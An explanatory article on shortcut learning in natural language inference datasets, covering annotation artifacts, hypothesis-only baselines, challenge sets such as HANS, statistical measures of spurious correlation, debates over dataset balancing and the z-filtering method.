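# Filtering, annotation guidelines and synthetic data against shortcuts in language training sets

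## Shortcuts in language training data

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule based on a feature that accompanies the correct answer in the training set. The rule works on similar data but fails when the feature and the answer no longer occur together. Language models learn shortcuts from unintended regularities in their training text. In one widely used collection of sentence pairs, every pair whose second sentence contains the words "nobody is" has the label "contradiction", so a model can label those pairs correctly from those two words alone. Some researchers respond by changing how a model learns. Others change the training data by deleting examples, rewriting the instructions for the people who produce them, or using machines to edit examples and generate new ones.

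In supervised training, developers give a model a large set of inputs, each with its correct answer, or label. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions on those inputs come close to the labels. This procedure does not distinguish a good reason for a label from a coincidence. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and a label that the task does not justify. Researchers disagree about which links count as spurious. One proposed criterion is a z-statistic, which measures how far a word's label frequencies differ from those in unbiased data.

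### Sentence pairs and the people who write them

Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from natural language inference (NLI). The model reads a premise and a hypothesis, and must say whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, gives a typical pair for each label:

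| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A dog runs in a field | An animal is outside |
| Neutral | Guy on his dirt bike doing tricks | The man is practicing for BMX |
| Contradiction | A boy in a large pool | Nobody is in a pool |

The pairs come from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, which has about 550,000 of them. Crowd workers, people who do small tasks online, read photo captions and wrote three sentences for each: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. A second dataset, MultiNLI or MNLI, used the same procedure on fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres.

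Anyone who has to write many such sentences will settle into habits. The easiest way to contradict a caption is to negate it. To write something certainly true, people make the caption vaguer, so that a dog becomes an animal and a field becomes "outdoors". To write something merely possible, they add a purpose that no photo could show. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found all of these habits in the word statistics of SNLI and named the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. They also found that the median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer, probably because workers often made an entailed sentence by deleting words from the premise.

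The problem is the distribution of examples, in which "animal" appears too often with one label and too rarely with the others. The individual examples can still be correct. If a dog is in a field, then an animal is outdoors, and a model should learn that.

### The hypothesis-only test

If a label depends on the relation between two sentences, a classifier that sees only one of them should do little better than guess. Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model, on SNLI's sentence pairs and got 89.4% accuracy. The same model still reached 61.6% when trained on the hypotheses alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

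In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues used a simple text classifier that counts words and word pairs, and it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly without the premise. On MNLI's two test sets, it got 53.9% and 52.3%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always choosing the most common label. Its accuracy on SNLI was 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for the most common label.

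The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets in which people wrote the hypotheses, which fits the explanation based on writers' habits. But human authors are evidently not the only source of giveaways. On one dataset that researchers had converted automatically from another task, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, better than the best published system that read both sentences (80.6%).

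Román Jaimes argues that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably rests on spurious correlations. This seems too strong a conclusion, since one model may solve an example by reading it properly even if another solves it from a cue. Hypothesis-only scores also depend on the classifier (word counting in 2018 scored higher than ELECTRA-Small in 2025), so it is better to treat each one as a lower bound on how well the labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone.

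A model also may not use every cue in its training data. In MNLI, the word "never" raises the odds of contradiction by a factor of 2.86, but Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that this alone does not show whether a model trained on MNLI relies on the word. To test for reliance, they had a language model edit suspicious features out of sentence pairs while keeping the correct label, then checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. They tested two pretrained language models from before 2020, BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on the same dataset. Of ten candidate features, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six.

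### Kinds of shortcut, and tests that expose them

Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, sort the biases behind shortcuts into four kinds:

- Lexical bias: particular words go with a label, as "never" goes with contradiction.
- Overlap bias: the two texts share many words, and the model takes the shared words as evidence for its answer.
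- Position bias: the answer sits in the same place in most training passages, say always in the second sentence.
- Style bias: a manner of writing goes with a label, whatever the text means.

An ordinary test set will not expose these shortcuts, because it comes from the same annotators as the training set and contains the same artifacts. Researchers have therefore built tests on which a shortcut fails.

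SNLI-hard is the easiest of these test sets to build. Gururangan and colleagues took SNLI's test set and kept only the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. The best of the three NLI systems they retrained scored 86.5% on the full test set, 72.7% on the hard part and 93.4% on the easy part. However, the hard part was selected using one simple classifier, and a stronger one might still find cues in it.

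HANS, by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, goes after overlap. It contains 30,000 pairs built from templates, and every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Half of the pairs are entailments and half are not. The templates target three rules of thumb:

- A premise entails any sentence made from its words. This fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
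- A premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- A premise entails any complete clause inside it. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

MNLI's training data favors such rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the first rule and 261 that contradict it. BERT trained on MNLI scored 84% on MNLI's own test set, but on the HANS pairs where the rules give the wrong answer it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for the three rules, well below the 50% expected from chance. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS overall, with nearly the same accuracy on both labels, so their mistakes do not seem to come from these rules.

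When the same researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%. This suggests that the data was the main problem, but it also shows a weakness of the test, since a model can learn the templates. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the added pairs, BERT still did well on several of them but got 0% on passive sentences that were entailments, presumably because most passives in the added pairs were non-entailments.

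Contrast sets are made without templates. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small changes to existing test examples, usually so that the correct label changes while the rest of the wording, including any artifacts, stays the same. Consistency is the share of examples for which a model gets the original and every altered version right. On IMDb film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited reviews, and its consistency was 77.8%. Human accuracy was almost unchanged (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edits had not simply made the reviews harder. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, a specialised model dropped from 79.9 to 54.2 on a score that gives credit for partly correct answers. Gardner and colleagues note that a contrast set can expose a model's errors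 but cannot prove the model right, since nobody can write out every nearby variant.

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires no new examples, but someone must first identify a suspect feature. The test set is then split by label and by whether the feature is present, and the lowest score among the groups is reported. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) splits MNLI into six groups, using its three labels and the presence or absence of negation words. BERT averaged 82.5% and scored 65.7% on its worst group. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples were entailments with a negation word, so errors on them added little to the average loss that ordinary training minimizes.

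### Changing the data or changing the training

Data-side methods change which examples the learning algorithm sees, or what those examples contain, but not the algorithm itself. Training-side methods keep the examples and change the objective, the quantity that training minimises. Reweighting, for instance, makes hard examples count for more. Sagawa and colleagues minimised the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, and also stopped training early. This raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered its average accuracy by 1.4 points. Product-of-experts starts with a "bias-only" model, which might see only the hypotheses. Developers freeze that model and train the main one on the combined prediction softmax(log p + log b), where p is the main model's probability for each label and b is the bias-only model's. Where b is already high for the right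 label, the combined prediction is nearly right, so training does little to teach the main model the same cue. The boundary between data-side and training-side methods is not entirely clear, and Du and colleagues class reweighting as data-centric although it alters no example. Anyone can train any model on a repaired dataset, which is a practical advantage. But according to Du and colleagues, people can repair only the biases they have recognised, a limit that also applies to training on named groups.

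### Do current models still take shortcuts?

BERT is old, and today's large models mostly answer NLI questions without any training on SNLI or MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models in November 2026, among them DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-27B and Grok 4.7. They deleted every noun from the sentence pairs and measured how much of its above-chance performance each model kept:

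R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

OLMo 3 32B, an open model, scores 89.3% on intact MNLI pairs and has an R of 70, so it still gets more than 72% right with the nouns removed. Size made little difference, as OLMo 3 7B had an R of 68 on MNLI. Across all the systems that answer directly, including an older RoBERTa for comparison, R ranged from 36 to 72 on MNLI but only from 14 to 29 on ANLI. ANLI's annotators were asked to write hypotheses that fool strong models, and *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that hypothesis-only models do poorly on the dataset.

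The models may have seen MNLI during pretraining, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). The researchers then kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never". All seven models tested on this version now kept less of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (42–59%) than on the cue-free ones (62–74%). Cues in the small words can explain this reversal, which memorisation cannot.

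These models can do inference, since they scored 93–98% on intact cue-free pairs. A reader who gets a sentence without its nouns has to guess from what is left, and guessing "contradiction" from "not" is sensible. The experiment therefore shows that the models can exploit the cues, but it is weaker evidence of how much they rely on them when the whole sentence is there. Two language models wrote the new hypotheses, and usually only one volunteer checked each pair. Grok 4.7, the one model that reasons before it answers, kept nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), but it was tested on only 400 items per task.

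Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a specific dataset, can reintroduce shortcuts. Du and colleagues describe an experiment in which RoBERTa-large resisted the overlap rule before fine-tuning but adopted it as the amount of labelled data grew. The problem persists in newer model families. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA model fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI got 39.2% of the HANS non-entailment pairs right, and a Qwen model got 45.1%. Both scores are far above BERT's from 2019 but below the 50% expected from random guessing.

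Shortcuts can also depend on sentence structure rather than single words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, giving each type of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's genre, its own fixed sequence of parts of speech. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the facts correctly with the familiar sequence, and 93% even when antonyms replaced key words and destroyed the meaning. With a sequence from another type of fact, it completed only 40%. The 1-billion-parameter model fell almost as far, from 93% to 42%. Because the team planted this correlation, the experiment measures how readily a model learns one, but not how common such correlations are in ordinary training text. The team also tested OLMo-2-7B, with no planted correlation, on Sentiment140, a set of short messages to be labelled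 by mood. Its score fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the prompt used a sentence pattern from a different domain.

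## Deciding which correlations are spurious

Counting words reveals many correlations between words and labels in any large dataset, so removing the spurious ones from a training set requires a rule for recognising them. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) groups the reasons 287 papers give for rejecting a correlation into four kinds: the correlation is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or it does harm.

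On one influential definition, the link between the word "amazing" and positive film reviews is just as spurious as the link between "nobody" and contradiction. This is so even though "amazing" seems unobjectionable on all four counts: it bears on the reviewer's opinion, it works for most new reviews, human readers notice it, and it harms no one.

### Four ways to measure a correlation

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a label occurs with a word and how often it occurs overall:

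PMI(w, l) = log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

Here p(l | w) is the share of the word's uses that have label l, and p(l) is the label's share of the whole dataset. PMI is zero if the word makes no difference to how common the label is. Gururangan and colleagues used PMI to find the artifacts in SNLI. Besides negations, they found "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

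PMI works badly for rare words. Each label has about a third of SNLI's examples, so a word that occurs once, in a contradiction, has a PMI of log 3, or 1.10 with natural logarithms. The phrase "nobody is" has the same PMI, though it occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw counts. If that means 100 imaginary uses with each label, the single-use word's share of uses in contradictions drops from 1 to 101/301, barely above a third, while the share for "nobody is" only drops to 0.90. This works, but the number 100 is arbitrary.

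Local mutual information (LMI) handles rare words by multiplying PMI by the frequency of the word and label together:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used local mutual information to rank phrases in FEVER, a dataset of claims that a model must check against written evidence. The top phrase for refuted claims was "did not", and 83% of its uses were in refuted claims. But "to be" ranked above "unable to" because it is more common, even though only 50% of its uses were in refuted claims, compared with 88% for "unable to".

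Román Jaimes ran into the same problem on SNLI, where LMI ranked "in the" as the top phrase for contradiction. The proposed remedy, log-frequency LMI, dampens the effect of frequency:

LF-LMI(w, l) = log count(w, l) × log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

Under plain LMI, five of the top fifteen phrases had contradiction shares below 0.5, and only one was an explicit negation. With the logarithm, all fifteen had shares of at least 0.83, and five were negations.

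Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, turned to a standard statistical test instead. (Gardner also led the work on contrast sets.) Let p̂ be the observed share of a label among the word's n uses, and p₀ the share expected without bias. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

The denominator of z is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. When thousands of words are tested, many will reach a z of 2 by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI and wanted at most a 1% risk of even one false alarm, which requires a threshold of about z = 5.

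The table compares the measures for two phrases, each paired with the contradiction label. The counts, shares and LMI values come from Román Jaimes, as does the LF-LMI of "nobody is". The other values follow from the formulas, with natural logarithms and p₀ = 1/3.

| | "nobody is" | "in the" |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,784 | 33,127 |
| Share with contradiction | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| PMI | 1.10 | 0.23 |
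| LMI (with counts in place of p(w, l)) | 1,962 | 3,269 |
| LF-LMI | 8.26 | about 2.2 |
| z | about 60 | about 33 |

Only LMI ranks "in the" first. That ranking has some basis, since "in the" occurs in about 2,900 more contradictions than it would if its uses were split evenly among the three labels, compared with about 1,200 more for "nobody is". Román Jaimes calls "in the" uninformative, which is nearly true for any single example. But its z of 33 means that the link is not due to chance, even if the true value is somewhat lower because each worker wrote many hypotheses and the formula treats all uses as independent.

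The z-statistic measures the strength of the evidence for a correlation, which is easy to confuse with the strength of the correlation itself. "Nobody has" occurs 340 times in SNLI, always in contradictions, yet its z of about 26 is lower than that of "in the". Decisions about what to remove should therefore also consider the share of a phrase's occurrences that have the same label.

The test also works for labels that are not equally common. Fang, Do and colleagues (2023), in *CKBP v2*, applied it to about 5,000 commonsense statements, 22% of them plausible, setting p₀ to each label's overall share. They flagged 83 of 3,852 words and concluded that the dataset has relatively few artifacts. However, the test can miss strong correlations in a small dataset, which weakens this conclusion. By the formula, a word used only 20 times would be flagged only if at least about 64% of those uses were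 in plausible statements.

None of the four measures separates spurious correlations from legitimate ones. Ravuru and Srivastava ranked words by PMI in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the top ten were all insults, which are good evidence of toxicity. The worrying correlations in this dataset involve mentions of demographic groups, but the list contained none of the eight identities annotated in the dataset.

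### The competency assumption

Gardner and colleagues treat every correlation between a single feature and the label as spurious, so they don't have to sort good correlations from bad. They define a competency problem as a task in which no feature by itself carries information about the label. This means that p(y | x) must be 0.5 for every feature x when there are two labels, and 1/3 for SNLI, which has three. They argue that language understanding is a competency problem because the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and does not judge a review by that word alone. The correlation between "amazing" and praise is real, but in their view it reflects how people happen to write reviews.

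People who write or collect examples break this assumption, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to show how. Imagine a person who draws examples from an unbiased source. Whenever an example has feature x together with label 0, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. Now take 200 examples with the feature, 100 for each label. The person keeps all 100 with label 1 and, on average, 100 × (1 − r) of those with label 0. The share of label 1 among the examples kept is therefore

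p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The paper derives the same result from a recurrence relation, in which the feature's frequency cancels out. The share is 0.5 without bias (r = 0) and 1 with complete rejection (r = 1), which is nearly the case for "nobody" in SNLI.

Suppose the bias is mild, with r = 0.2. The share is then 1/1.8, or 0.556, and it stays there however much data the person collects. But z grows with the number of uses:

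z = (0.556 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n) = 0.111 × √n

With 100 uses of the feature, z is about 1.1 and nobody would notice the bias. z reaches 5 only near 2,000 uses and is about 11 at 10,000. These values vary by about 1 in either direction by chance, because the variance of the observed share is p(1 − p)/n, which equals (1 − r)/(2 − r)² divided by n. The paper squares (1 − r)/(2 − r)², apparently by mistake, since at r = 0 that would give a fair coin a variance of 1/16 per toss instead of 1/4. The test does not depend on this formula.

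More data from the same biased process will therefore not remove an artifact. Gardner and colleagues also conclude that datasets deviate further from the competency assumption as they grow, but this conclusion needs qualifying. A larger dataset makes the same bias easier to detect, and perhaps easier for a model to learn, but does not make it stronger. For example, a random sample of about 24% of SNLI showed far fewer artifacts than the full training set, although its sentences were just as biased. Sampling roughly halved every z-statistic, so words with values between 5 and 10 fell below the threshold.

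Gardner and colleagues claim only that rejecting examples in this way gives a result resembling what biased writers produce, not that writers actually do it. Under the model, hiring more annotators should help when their biases are unrelated, because the biases partly cancel out, but not when everyone has read the same instructions or shares the same social prejudices.

### Do models pick up weak correlations?

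Many words with a high z have only slightly uneven label shares. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment. If models ignored such words, the long list of artifacts would matter little.

Gardner and colleagues checked this with inputs of a single word. They took the words with at least 20 uses, assigned each to the label for which its z was largest, and picked the 50 highest and 50 lowest for each label. They then gave a trained model each word twice, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once the other way round. Finally, they compared the probability that the model gave to the label in question for the high-z and the low-z words:

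| Training data | Label | Difference in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | +14.7 |
| SNLI | Neutral | +7.9 |
| SNLI | Contradiction | +12.5 |
| RTE | Entailment | +2.2 |

The SNLI model was ALBERT and the RTE model was RoBERTa, both from before 2021. RTE, another entailment dataset, has about a hundredth as many examples as SNLI, which probably explains its small effect.

These results show that training leaves a preference attached to individual words, including common ones. That preference may not affect predictions on full sentences, however. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs were very unnatural, and a model given one word and a blank has little else to base a prediction on. Ravuru and Srivastava edited features out of complete sentence pairs instead. They found that in MNLI, having "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the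 hypothesis raises the odds of contradiction tenfold, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this pattern.

### Can anyone balance everything?

If every single-word correlation is spurious, the obvious remedy is to balance the dataset by adding or removing examples until no word predicts the label. But careless deletion can create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018, for example, that removing every contradiction with the word "no" would leave "no" mostly in neutral and entailed examples.

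Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to the goal itself. They begin by extending the argument of Gardner and colleagues. If context can reverse the meaning of "good", it can also reverse "very good", so pairs of words should be just as suspect as single words. Their example is a training set for sentiment with four texts:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
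| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label and every z is zero. A model can still label all four phrases correctly by memorising the word pairs. It will then label "not very good" positive, because it contains "very good", and it will have no basis for labelling "good" on its own.

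The example is a fair objection to treating a clean z-plot as proof that a dataset has no shortcuts. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) notes the same limitation. It tests benchmark questions with a simple classifier trained on single words and word pairs together, which can show whether combinations of features predict the answer.

Someone could respond by balancing pairs as well, then triples, and so on. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this destroys what the model is supposed to learn. They use the XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

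| Original input | Label | Added input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | * 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | * 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | * 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | * 1 1 | 1 |

In the original data, each single input value occurs equally often with both labels, so a model can learn XOR only from pairs of inputs. After the additions, each pair also occurs equally often with both labels, so the pairs no longer predict the label.

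This example is slightly flawed, because if the asterisk counts as a third symbol, a model can still get every label right by learning that the asterisk reverses the answer. The paper's general argument does not depend on the example, though. If the longest document has n features, balancing every combination of up to n features means balancing whole documents. Each text would then have to occur equally often with every label, and no model could learn anything from that.

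Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument rules out complete balancing, which hardly anyone wants, but it also shows that the competency assumption gives no principled point at which to stop balancing. The reason for distrusting small features is that context can change what a word or phrase implies about the label. That reason weakens as features get larger, because the dataset contains no further context for a whole document. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough signal, and whether an algorithm could find it.

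### Correlations as default knowledge

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that a perfectly balanced dataset would be desirable. Text leaves most things unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with defaults. When they wrote, the sensible answer to "Who is president of the United States?" was Joe Biden, but the answer is Donald Trump if the question concerns 2019 and Josiah Bartlet if it concerns the first season of *The West Wing*. Common sense also relies on defaults, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift, which is usually true even though some gifts disappoint. A model would not learn this from a dataset in which gifts please and displease people equally often.

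The objection is reasonable for correlations that reflect facts about the world, but it doesn't justify keeping the typical artifact. A model that links "cat" with contradiction, for example, has learned only that many of SNLI's photo captions describe dogs. The objection also matters less if a model learns its default assumptions elsewhere. Language models learn a great deal about presidents and gifts from general text before anyone trains them on a labelled dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves rely on this when they recommend giving pretrained models a few examples instead of a large training set.

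The researchers also take two positions on what a model should do when context is missing. They argue in one part of the paper that it should default to the usual meaning, and in another that it should decline to answer or ask the user. To support the second view, they give the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which does not reveal whether the writer liked the film. A RoBERTa model trained on film reviews called it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for explaining predictions each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. This single example illustrates an unwanted default, but the researchers say that it does not show how common the problem is.

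They make an exception for social biases, such as links between professions and gender, where they see good reason to keep a model from learning any default. They also concede that balancing removes some spurious correlations, improves generalisation and makes training cheaper. They object to the aim of removing all spurious correlations, which does not weaken the case for balancing a few well-chosen features.

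### Features that the answer depends on

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) responds to Gardner and colleagues by arguing that correlations differ in kind. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Other reviewers may dislike pizza, but hardly any will use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein calls a label counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature would not change the label.

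The paper explores the difference with a toy grammar. Every sentence has a subject (pizza or sushi), a verb that may be negated ("is" or "isn't") and an adjective (such as "delicious" or "disappointing"). A number α sets how strongly the subject and the sentiment are correlated. With α = 0.4, for example, 70% of pizza sentences are positive. This is a classic spurious correlation, and setting α to zero removes it.

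Negation makes balancing harder. Suppose that 90% of positive sentences have the form "is delicious" and 10% "isn't disappointing", while 90% of negative sentences have the form "is disappointing" and 10% "isn't delicious". "Isn't" then doesn't predict the label, but 90% of the uses of "delicious" are positive. To balance "delicious" without changing the positive sentences, 90% of the negative ones would have to read "isn't delicious". That would make "isn't" predict a negative label 90% of the time, a correlation much like SNLI's negation artifact.

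In this grammar, both words are uninformative only if people negate exactly half the time, whatever they want to express. Nobody writes like that, and a larger grammar would add more such conditions. Eisenstein concludes that in natural text, it would be extremely rare for every single word to be uncorrelated with the label. Even if that happened, changing "is" to "isn't" would still reverse the sentiment, so a zero correlation does not mean that a model should ignore the word. Eisenstein proposes concentrating on features that correlate with the label even though changing them would not change the label. Counting cannot identify these features, so someone has to know, for instance, that a film review's verdict does not depend on which actors it names.

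Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn this distinction into two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity applies to examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if something else took the feature's place.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to examples that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

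Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. A director's name in a film review has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant. The hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", but it would not without the word "not". The word is therefore necessary in this example, but it is not sufficient, because many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is also necessary but not sufficient. Joshi and colleagues admit that almost every feature is somewhat spurious by the strict definition, and estimating the probabilities requires people to relabel altered examples.

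The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features predicts what balancing will do. They tested this on MNLI with RoBERTa-large, using "!!" added to the end of some hypotheses as the irrelevant feature and word overlap as the necessary one. For each feature, they divided the examples into two groups by the feature's value, balanced the labels within each group, then trained on one group and tested on the other. Accuracy hardly changed with "!!" but changed a lot with overlap. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, although overlap had not predicted the label in their training data.

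Joshi and colleagues' explanation is that high-overlap and low-overlap examples require different knowledge. A high-overlap entailment may depend on "whole week" meaning "entire week", while a low-overlap one may depend on knowing that northern Canada is cold. Their test is harsher than ordinary balancing, which keeps both groups in the training set. It shows that a model trained on balanced data is still affected by overlap, but not that balancing is useless. They say balancing generally helps, because the model sees relatively more of the rare combinations it would otherwise fail to learn.

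The models' internal representations fit this account. The team measured how easily a simple classifier could read each feature from them. Balancing by subsampling cut the score for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2 but left the score for overlap almost unchanged, at 3.5 before and 3.6 after. Erasing overlap from the representation sharply reduced accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments, whereas erasing "!!" did little damage.

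The same paper gives a reason for caution about HANS, the template-based overlap test. RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of the HANS non-entailments right, but 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailments in MNLI. BERT got 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, so some of the models' errors on it may come from unfamiliar grammar instead of reliance on overlap.

Ravuru and Srivastava see negation differently, as logically independent of the relation between premise and hypothesis. They contrast it with sentiment words, which they regard as the very thing a sentiment task measures. The two views are compatible. Deleting "not" can change the answer for a given pair, so removing it is dangerous. But across all possible premises "not" does not favour any particular answer, which is why it is an artifact in SNLI.

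### What remains of the competency assumption

Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful cue for classifying film reviews, and call it a red herring only if the goal is a machine that understands how people express sentiment. They also applied the z-statistic to a grammatical task, deciding whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun before it. In that task they exempted the combination of "have" and "of", because "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or odd constructions. The exemption is sensible, but it rests on knowledge of English rather than on the statistic, and Eisenstein says such decisions need that kind of knowledge.

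Treating all simple correlations as equally spurious therefore fails as a general rule for training data. It is more defensible for tests of understanding, which are meant to prevent models from succeeding through isolated cues. The weaker premise that no single word should determine the label in every context withstands all the objections. So does the account of biased sampling, because it assumes only a consistent preference for some combinations of word and label. It explains how artifacts arise even if one rejects the accompanying definition of spuriousness.

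Another possible target is to keep part of a correlation instead of removing it completely. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) describes a training-side method that estimates how much a feature really affects the label, then penalises the model for relying on it more or less than that. A target of zero is a special case, suitable for features that are irrelevant or that the model must ignore for fairness.

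For someone repairing a dataset, the z-statistic is best used to list features whose correlation with the label may be spurious. The next step is to replace each feature in a sample of examples and see whether the correct label changes. If the label rarely changes, as with a director's name, balancing is safe. If it often changes, as with "not", balancing may still help, but the model also needs enough examples in which the rest of the sentence leads to a different answer.

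## Filtering out examples whose features co-occur too often

The most direct way to balance a dataset is to delete examples, which requires no new text or annotators. But someone has to name the features in advance, and many of the deleted examples will be good ones. Researchers have filtered sentence pairs based on which words often appear with a label, and facts based on which names often appear together, such as Toronto and Canada.

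### Z-filtering

*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) introduces z-filtering, which uses the z-statistic to select examples. It builds a new dataset from an old one in batches. Before each batch, it computes the z-statistic of every feature for every label, using only the examples accepted so far, and lists the features with the highest values for each label (20 per label in the experiments). It then rejects any example in the batch that has a feature listed for its own label, and adds the rest to the new dataset.

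The invented dataset below has two labels. The filter tracks three words in the hypotheses ("nobody", "outside" and "eating") and lists one word per label. With two labels, the z-statistic simplifies to (a − b) / √(a + b), where a and b are the number of times the word occurs with the label and with the other label, respectively.

| Batch | Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
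| 1 | Children play in a garden | Nobody is outside | Contradiction | Accept |
| 1 | A family has lunch | Nobody is eating | Contradiction | Accept |
| 1 | A man mows a lawn | A man is outside | Entailment | Accept |
| 1 | Two people sit on a beach | Two people are outside | Entailment | Accept |
| 2 | A chef fries an egg | Nobody is cooking | Contradiction | Reject |
| 2 | A dog runs in a field | A dog is outside | Entailment | Reject |
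| 2 | The pool is empty | Nobody is swimming | Entailment | Accept |
| 2 | The house is empty | Nobody is inside | Entailment | Accept |
| 2 | A girl is asleep | A girl is eating | Contradiction | Accept |
| 3 | A baby is crying | Nobody is awake | Contradiction | Accept |
| 3 | A man is asleep | A man is eating | Contradiction | Reject |

The new dataset starts empty, so there are no statistics yet and the whole first batch is added. "Nobody" now occurs in two contradictions and no entailments, which gives it a z of 2/√2, or 1.41, the highest for contradiction. "Outside" has the highest z for entailment, at 1/√3, or 0.58.

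In the second batch, the filter therefore rejects the contradiction with "nobody" and the entailment with "outside". It accepts the two entailments with "nobody", because that word is listed only for contradiction. These entailments lower the z of "nobody" to 0, and "eating" replaces it on the list because it now has two contradictions and no entailments. In the third batch, the filter accepts a contradiction with "nobody" and rejects one with "eating".

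The rejected pairs have correct labels, and the filter would have accepted "Nobody is cooking" if it had come one batch later, so the result depends partly on the order of the examples. The filter also always lists the same number of features, however weak their correlations.

Wu and colleagues used these features:

- every word and every pair of adjacent words, counted separately for premise and hypothesis
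- the length of the hypothesis, and its length relative to the premise
- the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise
- the label that a hypothesis-only BERT model predicts
- a dummy feature that every example has

The dummy feature keeps the labels in balance. If contradictions become too common in the new dataset, the dummy feature's z for contradiction rises until the feature enters the list. The filter then rejects all contradictions until the share of other labels has risen enough.

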